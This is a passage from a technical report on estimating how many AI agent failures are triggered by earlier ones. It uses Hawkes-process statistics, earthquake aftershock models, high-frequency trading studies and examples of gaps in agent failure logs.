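Models with quite different values of n can pass the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. In *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data*, Lallouache and Challet (2014) fitted eight kernels to 1,090 hourly records of euro–dollar trades. A single exponential fitted badly. The other seven had similar average p-values, from 0.52 to 0.69, but their average estimates of n ranged from 0.64 to 0.77. The test can reject a poor kernel, but it could not show whether 64% or 77% of the trades were triggered.

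Passing the test is also weak evidence that any triggering occurred. The test checks whether past failures predict the rate of new ones, and they can do so when the failures share a common cause. Lee points out that the kernel captures common shocks and mechanically paired records just as it captures real reactions, because it is the only part of the model that lets past events affect the rate.

Herrera-Marín shows that slow triggering can be hard to distinguish from extra background events, even with plenty of data. One simulation compared a process with n = 0.8 to one with n = 0.78, in which extra background events replaced the slowest triggering. A test given both exact models and about 100,000 events still chose the wrong model 40% of the time. When the same difference of 0.02 was spread evenly over the kernel, the error rate was 2%. An ordinary residual test uses less information, because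 it is not given a specific alternative to test against. Slow triggering, such as an agent rereading a faulty note weeks later, is therefore the hardest kind to detect from failure times.

### How wide the interval should be

The quickest way to get a confidence interval is from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. If the peak is sharp, small changes in the parameters make the recorded failure times much less probable, so the interval is narrow. Reinhart reports that in simulations of earthquake models, these intervals were heavily biased for short and moderate-length records.

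A parametric bootstrap simulates perhaps a thousand new logs from the fitted model, refits the model to each one, and takes the middle 95% of the estimates as the interval. This takes more computing but still assumes that the fitted model is correct. A block bootstrap relies less on that assumption because it builds new logs from whole days of the real log, drawn at random with repeats. In Lee's stock data, differences between days contributed more to the uncertainty of a month's estimate than estimation noise did. The same is likely for agents if a few bad days follow faulty releases, so resampling days is the safer choice.

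For the mean-variance shortcut, Herrera-Marín gives an approximate standard error of (1 − n)√(W/2T). With n = 0.5 and daily counts, the 95% interval is about 0.37 to 0.63 after a month of data and about 0.46 to 0.54 after a year. These intervals ignore the bias from windows that are too short. In Herrera-Marín's simulations of slow triggering, 95% intervals contained the true value in 89% to 94% of cases when the windows were long, but never when the windows were 12 to 16 times shorter.

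These intervals don't account for a wrong choice of kernel or background, and failures missing from the log add further error. Reinhart notes that even a complete log has this problem at its start and end. Failures triggered by ones from before the log began look like background events, and triggered failures that occur after it ends aren't counted, so the estimate of n tends to be too low.

### When there are many agents

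To estimate the cross-agent share, the model needs to know which agent failed each time, and it has to estimate the whole branching matrix. The table counts the matrix's entries together with a background rate for each agent and one decay rate for the whole fleet, and shows two ways to reduce the total:

| Agents | Every possible link | Each agent affected by itself and three others | Four roles with shared parameters |
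|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 111 | 51 | 25 |
| 50 | 2,551 | 251 | 25 |
| 200 | 40,201 | 1,001 | 25 |

If the fleet with 360 failures a month has 50 agents, each agent fails about seven times a month. The full model then has seven parameters for every failure, so fitting it without restrictions would mostly capture coincidences.

**Sparse matrices** set most of the links to zero. Rousseau, Rivoirard and Sulem (2025), in *Estimation in linear high dimensional Hawkes processes*, estimate the links without knowing in advance which are real. The log-likelihood splits into one part for each agent, so they can fit each agent separately and weigh different sets of possible influences on it. They prove that with enough data the result is almost as accurate as if they had known the true links, as long as only a few agents directly affect any one agent. This condition does not hold for an orchestrator that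 reads the work of 49 other agents.

Companies can also rule out links between agents that have no contact, though they could easily overlook a shared file like the one in the AI Village. Testing every remaining link separately risks false positives. Fifty agents have 2,450 possible links from one agent to another, so tests at the 5% level would report about 120 links even if none existed. *Hawkes Processes with Variable Length Memory* (2025) tests for absent links in simulated networks of ten components, with 5,000 events in each record. At 360 failures a month, the example fleet would take more than a year to reach that number.

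**Grouped matrices** give all agents in the same role the same parameters. The four-role model in the table has 25 parameters: 4 background rates, 16 branching ratios for the effect of one agent on another, 4 for the effect of an agent on itself, and the decay rate. The self-effects are separate so that the cross-agent share doesn't include failures an agent triggers in itself. Grouping is the more realistic option for most companies, since the number of parameters stays the same however many agents they add to these roles.

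Grouping hides differences within a role, such as one support agent that keeps repeating its own mistakes. *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026) offers a compromise in which each patient's branching ratio varies around a shared one, so the data from all patients help to estimate the ratio of a patient with few seizures. Applied to agents, this model would improve estimates of how often they trigger their own failures, but it would need extra terms for failures that pass between agents.

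*Estimation for High-Dimensional Hawkes Processes with Inhibition via CIR Approximation* (Belmabrouk, Ben Alaya and Erny, 2026) replaces the individual failure processes in a very large population with a simpler random process that approximates the whole population. This gives explicit formulas for the estimates and, unlike the linear model, allows a failure to make later ones less likely. The approach suits thousands of interchangeable agents, but it cannot show which agent's failures triggered another's.

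## Aftershock models and the effect of unrecorded events

The estimates so far assume that the log contains every failure that can trigger another. No earthquake catalogue meets this condition, because seismometers miss the smallest shocks, which are by far the most common. Seismologists have used a Hawkes process in which every event has a size to study how the missing shocks affect estimates of the triggered share.

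### The ETAS model

In the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, any earthquake can trigger others, including larger ones. The model adds four laws to the basic Hawkes process.

Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of an earthquake's size. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, the share of earthquakes at or above magnitude m is 10^(−b(m − m₀)), where m₀ is the smallest magnitude in the model. Since b is usually close to 1, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. An aftershock's size does not depend on the size of its parent.

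The productivity law gives the average number of aftershocks that an earthquake of magnitude m directly triggers:

ρ(m) = k × 10^(α(m − m₀))

The smallest earthquakes trigger k others on average, and α sets how quickly that number grows with magnitude. The law describes an average, and Sornette and Petrillo note in *Finite-Horizon Triggering Cores of Earthquake Sequences* (2026) that productivity varies even among earthquakes of similar magnitude.

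The Omori law spreads these aftershocks over time:

ψ(t) = θc^θ / (t + c)^(1 + θ)

Here t is the time since the parent, c is a short delay before the decay begins, and a smaller θ means a longer tail. With c = 0.001 days and θ = 0.2, half of the direct aftershocks come within 45 minutes, but 4% take more than 27 years.

The last law is a spatial kernel S, which makes aftershocks less likely further from the parent and spreads them over a wider area after a larger shock. Together the four laws give the intensity at time t and place x:

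λ(t, x) = μ(x) + Σ ρ(mᵢ) ψ(t − tᵢ) S(x − xᵢ, mᵢ)

The background rate μ(x) can differ from place to place. Since ψ and S each add up to 1, an earthquake's expected number of direct aftershocks is just its productivity. The branching ratio is therefore the productivity averaged over all sizes:

n = ∫ P(m) ρ(m) dm

where P(m) is the probability density of magnitude m. If α is below b and magnitudes have no upper limit, this comes to n = kb/(b − α), the form that Zhuang and Sornette (2026) use in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* If α equals b, the average is finite only with a largest magnitude m_max, and n is then close to kb ln(10)(m_max − m₀).

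Hainzl (2022), in *ETAS-Approach Accounting for Short-Term Incompleteness of Earthquake Catalogs*, simulates earthquakes between magnitude 2 and 7 with α = b = 1 and n = 0.8. Those settings imply the following:

| Magnitude | Share of all earthquakes | Direct aftershocks per earthquake | Contribution to n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 90% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 3 to 4 | 9% | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.9% | 18 | 0.16 |
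| 5 to 6 | 0.09% | 180 | 0.16 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.009% | 1,800 | 0.16 |

An earthquake in the bottom row triggers ten thousand times as many aftershocks as one in the top row, but it is also ten thousand times rarer, so the two groups trigger the same number in total. Fits to real catalogues usually give α below b, in which case the smaller earthquakes trigger more in total. With α = 0.8, earthquakes of a given magnitude together trigger 58% more aftershocks than those one magnitude larger.

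The largest shocks still cause the biggest bursts. Zhuang and Sornette show that once α is above b/2, rare, very productive earthquakes begin to dominate the fluctuations, even though small ones account for most of the triggering on average. A catalogue of large earthquakes can therefore appear to record bursts well while omitting most of the triggering.

If α is no greater than b, the model also needs a smallest triggering magnitude. Without one, the contributions of ever smaller earthquakes would make n infinite. Nobody can observe this limit directly. *The clock advance description of the Epidemic Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) model* (2025) argues that the limits in use are too high, because laboratory experiments find the same laws at far smaller sizes. It proposes a productivity ratio that stays finite with no lower limit, but that ratio is not a count of triggered events.

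### When the parent is missing from the record

Before 2005, researchers who fitted the model usually assumed that the smallest earthquake in their catalogue was also the smallest that could trigger another. *Apparent Clustering and Apparent Background Earthquakes Biased by Undetected Seismicity* (Sornette and Werner, 2005) separated these two magnitudes. The detection threshold, m_d, depends on the instruments and has fallen as networks improved, while the smallest magnitude that can trigger another earthquake, m₀, is a property of the Earth. If m₀ is lower than m_d, unrecorded earthquakes can trigger recorded ones.

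Suppose a network records only the earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above in Hainzl's simulation. Each of these directly triggers 48 others on average, but only 1% of the 48 reach magnitude 4, so the catalogue contains 0.48 children per earthquake. This means that 48% of the recorded earthquakes have a recorded parent. Since size does not depend on origin, 80% of the recorded earthquakes were triggered, and the remaining 32% have parents below magnitude 4. An analyst who finds no parent for them counts them as background, which raises the apparent background share from 20% to 52%.

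The 0.48 is the sum of the last three rows of the table. In general, the apparent branching ratio n_a keeps only the part of the average above the threshold:

n_a = n × (m_max − m_d)/(m_max − m₀), if α = b

n_a = n × [10^((b − α)(m_max − m_d)) − 1]/[10^((b − α)(m_max − m₀)) − 1], if α ≠ b

If α is 0.8 instead of 1 and the true n is still 0.8, the apparent share in the example drops from 48% to 26%.

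Sornette and Werner applied the formula to a published estimate that 55% of earthquakes above magnitude 3 were aftershocks. They could not correct the estimate with the formula alone, because both the true share, n, and the smallest triggering magnitude, m₀, were unknown. They obtained a second equation from the number of aftershocks that typically follow a mainshock of known size. Solving the two equations gave an m₀ of 1.2 and an n of about 75%. With a largest magnitude of 8, these values reproduce the published estimate, since 0.75 × (8 − 3)/(8 − 1.2) = 0.55.

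The correction depends heavily on that second equation. Sornette and Werner derived four versions of it from different aftershock studies. Another published estimate was about 45%, and its corrected value ranges from 45% to 80%, depending on the version.

Another problem is the assumption that an earthquake with an unrecorded parent ends up in the background. Li and colleagues report that Werner objected to this in 2008. The fit depends on how earthquakes cluster, not on which one actually triggered which. If a large shock triggers a tiny, unrecorded one that triggers a medium one, the catalogue still shows a medium shock soon after a large one nearby, and the fit can treat the large shock as the parent. The estimate therefore falls less than the formula predicts.

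The size of this effect is easy to work out for a fit that catches every such link. Trace an earthquake's ancestry back one step at a time. At each step there is a recorded parent with probability n_a, no parent with probability 1 − n, and otherwise an unrecorded parent whose own ancestry has to be traced. The share of recorded earthquakes with at least one recorded ancestor is therefore

n_a/(n_a + 1 − n)

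For Sornette and Werner's example this is 0.55/0.80, or 69%. These earthquakes all depended on an earlier recorded one, so they still count as triggered even if the direct parent is missing. Counted that way, the unrecorded earthquakes lower the triggered share from 75% to 69%, rather than to 55%. A real fit will miss some links, particularly slow or distant ones, so its estimate should fall between 55% and 69%.

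### Raising the size cut-off

Li and colleagues corrected for missing events without assuming a value for m₀. They studied California, New Zealand and the Sichuan–Yunnan region of south-west China, with 8,000 to 10,000 earthquakes from each. They let the background rate vary by location, because assuming a uniform rate pushes the estimate towards 1.

They distinguish three biases. The first comes from the boundaries of the study. An aftershock just inside the region may have its parent just outside it, and Harte (2012), in *Bias in fitting the ETAS model*, explains that the fit then counts the aftershock as background. The start and end of the record have the same effect, which is severe when the Omori tail is long. With c = 0.001 days and θ = 0.05, 45% of direct aftershocks come more than 27 years after their parent. Seif, Mignan and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating ETAS*, found that estimates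 of n from finite catalogues are 45% too low at θ = 0.05 and 5% too low at θ = 0.2.

The second bias, which Li and colleagues call the finite-size effect, comes from having a limited number of earthquakes and mainly makes the estimate vary more between samples. They call the third censoring, which is the loss of earthquakes that are too small to appear in the catalogue but can still trigger others.

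To measure censoring, they made it worse on purpose. They started from the lowest magnitude at which they considered each catalogue complete, raised the cut-off step by step, and refitted the model each time. The apparent ratio fell as more earthquakes disappeared. They then fitted a curve to the results:

n_app = n′ − A × 10^(p × cut-off)

where A and p are positive. The curve flattens at low cut-offs, and the level n′ that it approaches is the estimate with censoring removed. In New Zealand, for example, the fitted curve gives 0.63 at a cut-off of 5 and 0.68 at 4, and levels off at 0.70.

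A second step corrected for the boundaries. For each of several true values of n, they simulated 100 catalogues covering the same area and years as the real one. The simulation keeps track of every parent, so they could compare the apparent share directly with the true one. The relation was close to a straight line, which they used to convert n′ into a corrected n. The table shows both steps for the version that drew on the most surrounding data, with the first estimate read from the fitted curve:

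| Region | Lowest cut-off | Estimate there | Censoring removed | Boundaries corrected | Range over four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 3.5 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.71–0.74 |
| New Zealand | 4.0 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75–0.77 |
| South-west China | 3.0 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.79–0.84 |

All the corrected values are below 1. The four versions differ in how much data they include from outside the main region and period. Earlier work by Nandan and colleagues gave 0.79 for California and 0.61 for New Zealand, so the new estimate is lower for one region and higher for the other.

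The censoring correction is surprisingly small. In New Zealand it adds 0.02, and the curve begins to flatten at magnitude 3.4. If 3.4 is the smallest magnitude at which an earthquake can trigger others, Sornette and Werner's formula with α = b and a largest magnitude of 8 predicts an apparent ratio of 0.61 at a cut-off magnitude of 4, well below the 0.68 on the curve. Werner's objection would lead us to expect this.

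The objection also casts doubt on the most striking result, the limit below which earthquakes can't trigger others. Li and colleagues place this limit where the curve flattens, at about magnitude 4 in California, 3 in New Zealand and 2 in south-west China, and conclude that many small earthquakes may trigger nothing. But the curve could also flatten because the fit links earthquakes with missing parents to other members of the same cluster. Sornette and Werner say that researchers have observed aftershocks of magnitude-2 earthquakes, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 4. The California limit is also unstable, since one of the four versions gives 2.4. The corrected values of n are more believable than the limits.

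The method recovered the true n accurately in tests on synthetic earthquakes. But those earthquakes came from the ETAS model itself, so the tests do not show how well the method works if real earthquakes behave differently. The reported standard deviations, between 0.002 and 0.02, are also too small, because Li and colleagues set the uncertainty of the censoring correction to zero.

Later work has not solved the problem of hidden parents. *Pooling ETAS triggering parameters across subduction margins* (2026) uses a formula to convert productivity from one size threshold to another, but warns that this does not correct for unrecorded cascades.

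A model with a single n may also err in the other direction, giving a value too close to 1. Sornette (2026), in *Non-normal amplification in multitype Hawkes-ETAS models of earthquake triggering*, divides earthquakes into three types by how the fault slips and links the types with a branching matrix. When triggering runs mostly in one direction, from one type to the next, a cascade can grow for a few generations before it dies out, which may produce this error. The argument is theoretical so far. Like the earlier example of ten agents in a line, it counts more against using n to measure distance from runaway growth than against using it as the triggered share.

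### Gaps just after large shocks

The detection threshold is higher in the minutes after a large earthquake because the shaking hides smaller shocks, so the record is least complete when triggering is most intense. Hainzl quotes an empirical rule for California under which the catalogue is complete only above about magnitude 3.9 one minute after a magnitude-6 earthquake. The threshold falls to 2.5 after an hour and to 2 after about five hours.

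Hainzl models the gap with a single number, the blind time T. An earthquake goes unrecorded if it comes less than T after a larger one. If the true rate is R₀, the recorded rate is about

R = (1 − e^(−T R₀))/T

which can never exceed 1/T. With a blind time of one minute, no aftershock sequence can appear to exceed 1,440 earthquakes a day.

To test the idea, Hainzl simulated 100-day sequences with a magnitude-6 shock near day 10 and deleted every earthquake that fell within a minute of a larger one. In one example, 921 earthquakes remained, 60% of the original number. The standard ETAS fit was biased for every parameter. It estimated α at between 0.5 and 0.85 when the true value was 1, and it overestimated k, so it attributed too much triggering to small earthquakes and too little to large ones. Adding the blind time to the fit brought most parameters close to their true values, though c remained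 too high. For California's main aftershock sequences, the corrected model indicated more triggering than the standard fit did.

Leaving out the incomplete periods works less well. In the same example, removing the intervals that the empirical rule marks as incomplete would discard about a fifth of the recorded earthquakes, and 7% of the earthquakes in the remaining periods would still be missing. *ETAS-positive* (van der Elst, 2024) avoids estimating the threshold by fitting the model only to intervals that run from each earthquake to the next larger one. If the network could detect the first earthquake, it could probably detect a larger one soon after it.

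Ignoring the gaps also makes the results look too certain. Seif and colleagues found that the usual error estimates for the productivity and decay parameters were too small by a factor of eight on average, because they came from simulations with no missing aftershocks.

### What agents' logs leave out

These results come from earthquakes, so applying them to agents is an argument by analogy. The closest match to a small unrecorded shock is an error that an agent handles without logging. For example, a data agent might receive a customer record with no currency and guess dollars. Two hours later, an invoicing agent bills a Japanese customer a hundred times too much. The company records this as a background failure because the earlier error isn't in the log.

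A simple version of Sornette and Werner's argument doesn't require event sizes. Suppose a failure's chance of being logged does not depend on what triggered it. The apparent share of triggered failures is then the true share multiplied by the fraction of triggered failures whose direct parent is also in the log. If the true share is 60% and half of the parents are missing, the apparent share is 30%. As with earthquakes, a recorded grandparent can offset some of this loss when the direct parent is missing.

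Near misses also go unreported. For example, when a reviewing agent catches a wrong figure and sends the work back, nobody logs a failure, but the delay can make the next agent miss its deadline. Companies have little reason to record caught mistakes, and a fleet with good checks may have many more of these than uncaught failures.

Large incidents also create gaps in the log. Many alerting systems suppress minor alerts for a few minutes after a serious one, which is almost exactly Hainzl's blind time. If the window is five minutes, a burst of 30 failures an hour would appear in the log as about 11 an hour. An outage can be worse, because agents often send their logs through the same services they use for their work. Logging then stops altogether, even for severe failures.

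An outage gap can bias the share in either direction. It lowers the share by hiding retries and knock-on failures, but raises it by hiding agents that stopped independently because of the outage. Failures recorded after the gap may also look like background because their parents fall inside it. At a minimum, the analyst should leave the gap out of the integral in the log-likelihood. Otherwise the model is fitted as if no failures occurred during the gap, when they were probably most frequent.

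The boundary problem carries over more directly, because a company sees its own agents but not its suppliers'. If a supplier's purchasing agent sends a wrong delivery date, the failures this error directly triggers among the company's agents count as background. Failures that the company's own agents trigger elsewhere are missing from its record, so the estimated branching ratio is too low for the wider system.

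Seismologists can estimate how much triggering they are missing because they can measure magnitude, earthquake sizes follow a known law down to the detection threshold, and larger earthquakes trigger steadily more aftershocks. This correction does not carry over to agent failures, which have no established size law. Severity is usually a label chosen from a short list, and it describes the damage done, not the capacity to trigger more failures. The research agent's misread table was a medium-severity error of a single extra zero, but it led to a high-severity failure. A crash that stops an agent completely may trigger no further failures if no other agent was waiting for its work.

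The ETAS model also assumes that an aftershock's size does not depend on the size of the earthquake that triggered it. An agent's error may shrink as other agents correct it, as in the three-agent chains described earlier, or grow as they build on it. A company may also change the model behind its agents, and what it logs, several times a year, whereas the Earth's crust behaves in much the same way from one decade to the next.

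A company can still raise the cut-off and see how the estimate changes. With only low, medium and high severity, it would get three estimates. Li and colleagues' curve has three parameters, so it would pass through all three points whether or not it was right, and the company would have no basis for extending it to failures below the lowest label. The exercise is more useful as a warning. If dropping the low-severity failures cuts the triggered share from 50% to 20%, minor failures account for much of the triggering, and unlogged ones probably do too. If the share barely changes, the company learns less, because errors that agents handle without reporting may behave quite differently from the minor failures they report.

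## The disputed estimates from high-frequency trading

Electronic exchanges record almost every event, so missing parents are a much smaller problem in market data than in earthquake records. Even so, for the same market in the late 1990s, one team estimated that about 30% of events were triggered by earlier ones, and another estimated about 100%. Much of the gap comes from how the teams chose the kernel, how much of the record they fitted at once and how they handled time stamps. Anyone who fits the model to agents' failures faces the same choices.

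### Which price changes to count

A price can move because of news, or because an earlier move prompted traders to act. For example, a fall can set off automatic sell orders, which push the price down further. The investor George Soros called this kind of feedback *reflexivity*, and Filimonov and Sornette set out to measure it.

They counted changes in the mid-price, which is halfway between the best bid (the highest price anyone is offering to pay) and the best ask (the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell). Suppose the best bid is $10.00 and the best ask is $10.02. If one trader buys at $10.02, another sells at $10.00 and a third buys at $10.02, the price of the latest trade changes twice. The mid-price stays at $10.01 until somebody changes one of the offers or a trade uses one up.

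Using mid-price changes still doesn't separate every kind of clustering. A fund's single decision to buy in small slices over an hour may move the mid-price several times. Filimonov and Sornette count order splitting as part of reflexivity, but the later moves might well have happened without the earlier ones. Even a perfect estimate of n would therefore include some price changes that earlier ones did not trigger.

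### A share that rose from 30% to over 70%

Filimonov and Sornette studied E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows an index of large US companies. The mid-price changed 24,309,652 times during regular trading hours between January 1998 and August 2010. They fitted a Hawkes process with an exponential kernel to windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, then averaged the estimates over two months. They kept the windows short so they could treat the background rate as constant within each one.

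The average n was about 0.3 until mid-2000, rose to 0.6 by late 2002 and 0.7 by the end of 2006, and then stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. The researchers attributed the rise to high-frequency trading, in which computers place orders within fractions of a second. They cite estimates that it grew from less than 10% of equity orders in the early 2000s to more than 60% of US trading in 2009.

They also checked whether busier trading could explain the rise. They kept the number of price changes in each day but randomized their times, and the resulting estimates were far below those from the real data. The number of events alone therefore does not produce a high n. But randomizing the times removes both slow and fast clustering, so the check doesn't show whether triggering had become more common or just faster.

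The model fitted the short windows well. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected it in 0.12% of the 10-minute windows and 13% of the 30-minute windows, but in more than half of the one-hour windows. Filimonov and Sornette warned that their estimates were probably too low, because short windows separate many price changes from the earlier ones that triggered them.

### A share near 100% throughout

Hardiman and colleagues fitted a power-law kernel, which has a much longer tail, to data from the same market, two months at a time. Their estimate of n stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011, but the shortest delay at which one price change could trigger another fell roughly as fast as computers sped up.

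They suspected that this change in speed explained the earlier result and tested this by simulation. They set n to 1 for the whole period and changed only the shortest delay, using the values they had fitted to the market. For each two-month period they simulated 100 processes, took a 30-minute window from each, scattered the time stamps within each second as in the 2012 study, and fitted an exponential kernel. Although the true n was always 1, the average estimate was below 1 and rose steadily over the years, much like the 2012 curve.

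A 30-minute window captures more of the same triggering when trading is faster. The fitted kernel had a tail exponent of about 0.15, so the fraction of direct triggering that takes longer than a time t shrinks only as t^(−0.15). About 68% of the events that one event directly triggers come within 30 minutes if the shortest delay is one second, and about 84% do if it is ten milliseconds.

This simulation proves that the 2012 method could produce a false rise, but the real rise may still have been genuine, because a market in which triggering increased could give the same curve. Hardiman and colleagues agree that short-term triggering increased. The disagreement is about whether slower triggering had made up the rest all along.

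They also estimated the kernel from the autocovariance of five-minute counts over all 14 years, and again found an area of 1. Correlations in trading activity fade so slowly that their sum is infinite, and a stationary Hawkes process with a finite average rate can have such correlations only if n = 1. This argument assumes that triggering causes the correlations, but slow changes in the flow of news could also cause them.

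### The reply, bias by bias

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, examined six possible sources of error, mostly with simulated data for which they knew the true n:

| Source of error | Example | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| A few very long gaps between events | True n of 0.7 estimated as 0.98 | Up, with a power-law kernel |
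| Wrong kernel shape at short delays | Error of 0.2 or more one way, at most about 0.07 the other | Up or down |
| Events outside the window | True n of 0.99 estimated far too low | Down |
| Search stops at a false optimum | 1.105 instead of 0.075 | Up in this case |
| Joined trading days, with nights left out | No figure for the missing nights | Up or down |
| Bundled time stamps | True n of 0 estimated as 0.856 | Up |

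Long gaps matter because a model with a power-law kernel can fit a long wait as a slow reaction. An exponential kernel has only one time scale, and its estimates barely changed when Filimonov and Sornette added long gaps. To reach 0.98, they replaced 1% of the gaps with ones twice as long as the simulation's longest. That is harsher than the real market, where only 0.1% to 0.4% of gaps were more than twice the 99th percentile. But the most extreme real gaps were more than ten times that percentile, and in the simulation 0.17% of gaps were enough when each was five times the longest. The bias is probably real, but 0.28 is not a good guide to its size.

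**The kernel's shape at short delays** affects n even when the tail is the same. The Omori law from aftershock models is highest immediately after an event, whereas Hardiman and colleagues' kernel starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. Fitting their kernel to data simulated with the Omori law made n too high by 0.2 or more once the true value was above 0.3. Fitting the Omori law to data simulated with their kernel made n slightly too low. The direction of the error in a real market therefore depends on which shape is closer to the truth, and residual tests usually could not distinguish the two when n was below 0.7. Real traders do need time to react, as Hardiman and colleagues' kernel assumes, so these simulations alone do not show that the estimate near 1 was too high.

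**Window edges** are a reason to doubt the 2012 estimates. Filimonov and Sornette simulated a process with n = 0.99 and fitted an exponential kernel to 30-minute windows. The estimates were far too low when the tail exponent was 0.2 or less, a range that includes the value Hardiman and colleagues had found in the market. The estimates also rose slowly as the shortest delay fell, which supports the explanation for the false rise. Two-month windows have the same problem, but less severely. With an exponent of 0.15 and a shortest delay of one second, 5% of direct triggering takes more than 489 trading days.

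The most damaging objection to the estimate near 1 is that the search for the best fit can stop at a **false optimum**. For March and April 2001, a search from one starting point ended at n = 1.105, close to the published value, but a search of the whole range found a much better fit at n = 0.075. With the best fit for every period, n was low until 2002, rose until 2006 and then moved between about 0.8 and 1.1.

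But 0.075 is not a believable share for the market either. At that optimum, about 95% of direct triggering happens within a millisecond, while time stamps from those years could be wrong by a second or more. The better fit probably describes how the data provider wrote its records. A higher likelihood means that the parameters match the records more closely, and the records can include patterns that traders did not create.

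**Joining trading days** leaves out overnight activity. Hardiman and colleagues removed the nights and treated successive days' regular hours as one continuous record, but more than 30% of mid-price changes have come outside those hours since 2002, and 67% did in 2010. If news mostly moves prices at night and traders react during the day, the record keeps the reactions but loses the background events, so n comes out too high. It comes out too low if most of the news arrives during the day. Joining days with different levels of activity also raises n, because the change in level looks like clustering in the fit.

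**Bundled time stamps** make independent events look connected. The exchange sent updates in packets, and the data provider stamped them when it processed the packet. Before 2009, this typically made the times uncertain by half a second to a second. Hardiman and colleagues scattered events within a single millisecond, so events from the same packet appeared to follow each other almost instantly. Filimonov and Sornette simulated the effect with seven independent events a second and one packet a second. The estimated share of triggered events was 0.856, close to 6/7 (0.857), because in an average packet one event looks like background and the other six look triggered.

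Mid-price changes were much rarer than seven a second, averaging about 0.26 a second in 1998 and 1.5 in 2008, according to the 2012 study. With one-second packets, independent events at those rates would give a false n of about 0.12 for 1998 and 0.48 for 2008. Real price changes come in bursts, so more of them share a packet, but bundling alone is unlikely to explain a 1998 estimate of n near 1. Scattering events over the whole second, as the 2012 study did, largely avoids the bias but hides triggering faster than a second.

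Filimonov and Sornette concluded that the claim of constant criticality could not be supported and that their own results stood. Their evidence supports the first conclusion. It supports the second only if their results are taken to measure triggering over short delays, because their simulation of window edges shows how much slow triggering those results could miss.

### Later estimates

*Quantifying endogeneity of cryptocurrency markets* (2020) reports that Hardiman and Bouchaud responded with the mean-variance shortcut, which again supported a value near 1. The shortcut avoids the objections about kernel shape and false optima, but differences in activity between days also raise its estimate.

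Lallouache and Challet give the clearest picture of how the choices change n. They studied euro–dollar trades from the first three months of 2012, counting trades because their data did not show every mid-price change. Besides the hourly fits described earlier, they fitted whole days and pairs of days:

| Kernel | One hour | One day | Two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential | 0.41 | 0.48 | – |
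| Two exponentials | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Three exponentials | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Power law, 15 terms | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Power law, 30 terms | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The two power-law rows use the kernel shape that Hardiman and colleagues introduced. Each term fades half as fast as the one before, so adding 15 terms extends the kernel about 33,000 times further back. The added terms alone raised n from 0.81 to 0.98 on the same days of data. Part of the longer kernel's area lies at delays longer than the data record, so the n of 0.98 is partly an extrapolation.

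The rise from one hour to one day needs a different explanation. In the daily fits with three exponentials, the slowest effect had a time scale of less than three minutes, so an hour should have contained nearly all of it. The background is a more likely cause. It was fitted separately for each hour in the hourly fits but drawn through six points in the daily ones, so the daily kernel probably accounted for some of the changes in activity that the background missed.

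For whole days, a kernel with three exponentials gave the best balance of fit and simplicity, with n = 0.83. For pairs of days, no kernel reliably passed all the tests. The kernels that fitted best never had the highest n, which is why Lallouache and Challet put the share at about 80% rather than near 100%.

More recent estimates cover other markets. *Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (2026) finds n = 0.75 for Bitcoin mid-price changes, using an exponential kernel that lets some events have larger effects than others. It compares this with about 0.8 for Bitcoin in 2019, values near 1 for equity indices, and 0.4 to 0.7 for commodities such as sugar and wheat. The two Bitcoin values give each other only limited support, because the 2020 study preferred a power-law kernel rather than an exponential one.

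*Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) fits a branching matrix to electricity orders and finds the market close to critical in both calm and stressed periods. The matrix's spectral radius was only 0.0025 higher under stress. The paper treats the spectral radius as the share of orders that earlier orders triggered, but the two can differ widely when there are several types of event, as they did for the ten agents working in a line. The result is therefore better evidence about how close the market is to runaway growth than about the triggered share.

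How events are defined can matter as much as the choice of kernel. Lee studied eight US stocks from November 2016 to December 2017. Each stock trades on more than a dozen exchanges, and a central processor combines their quotes into one national best bid and ask. When a price moves, updates from two exchanges may reach the processor a fraction of a millisecond apart, so the combined record shows a single price move as two half-steps. About half of all recorded changes in these stocks created this or a similar brief state, and the model treated the second event of each pair as triggered by the first.

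Lee removed the effect by counting a new price level only if it lasted at least a millisecond. The raw data showed about three times as much triggering within one second as the cleaned data did. If half the events are spurious second steps, the raw n is about 0.5 plus half of the real n. Markets with a real n of 0.2 and 0.6 then appear to have an n of 0.6 and 0.8, so very different markets can look similar.

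In *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, a review, Hardiman's co-author Bouchaud (2024) writes that calibrations on market data give a feedback of about 0.8 or more "in all cases". That claim is too strong, given the commodity values and the hourly currency estimates, though it is looser than claiming a constant value of 1. Agreement around 0.8 would be stronger evidence if the studies did not share so many sources of upward bias.

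### What the dispute settled

Both teams accept that triggering within minutes became more common in the E-mini market between 1998 and 2010. Neither established what share of price changes was triggered by earlier ones when all delays are counted. The claim that this share was always close to 100% depends on using a very long kernel, joining separate trading days, and accepting a local optimum rather than the best one. The estimate of 70% to 80% depends on time windows that cut off slow triggering.

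More data would help little. Herrera-Marín proves a limit on how accurately any method can estimate n when triggering fades as a power law, even if the background is steady. With a tail exponent of 0.15, the worst-case error shrinks only as T^(−0.115), where T is the length of the record. Halving that error would take about 400 times as much data, compared with four times for a kernel that fades quickly. For a two-month record, that means about 68 years of data, and no market stays the same for that long.

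A triggered share is therefore incomplete without its time scale, kernel, window and definition of an event. Lee recommends reporting the area under the kernel up to a fixed delay, such as one or ten seconds. In the linear model, this area is the fraction of events directly triggered by an earlier event within that delay. It excludes triggering at longer delays, but the data are sufficient to estimate it. The one-second figure hardly changed when Lee modelled the background differently, whereas the total n did.

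### The same biases in agents' logs

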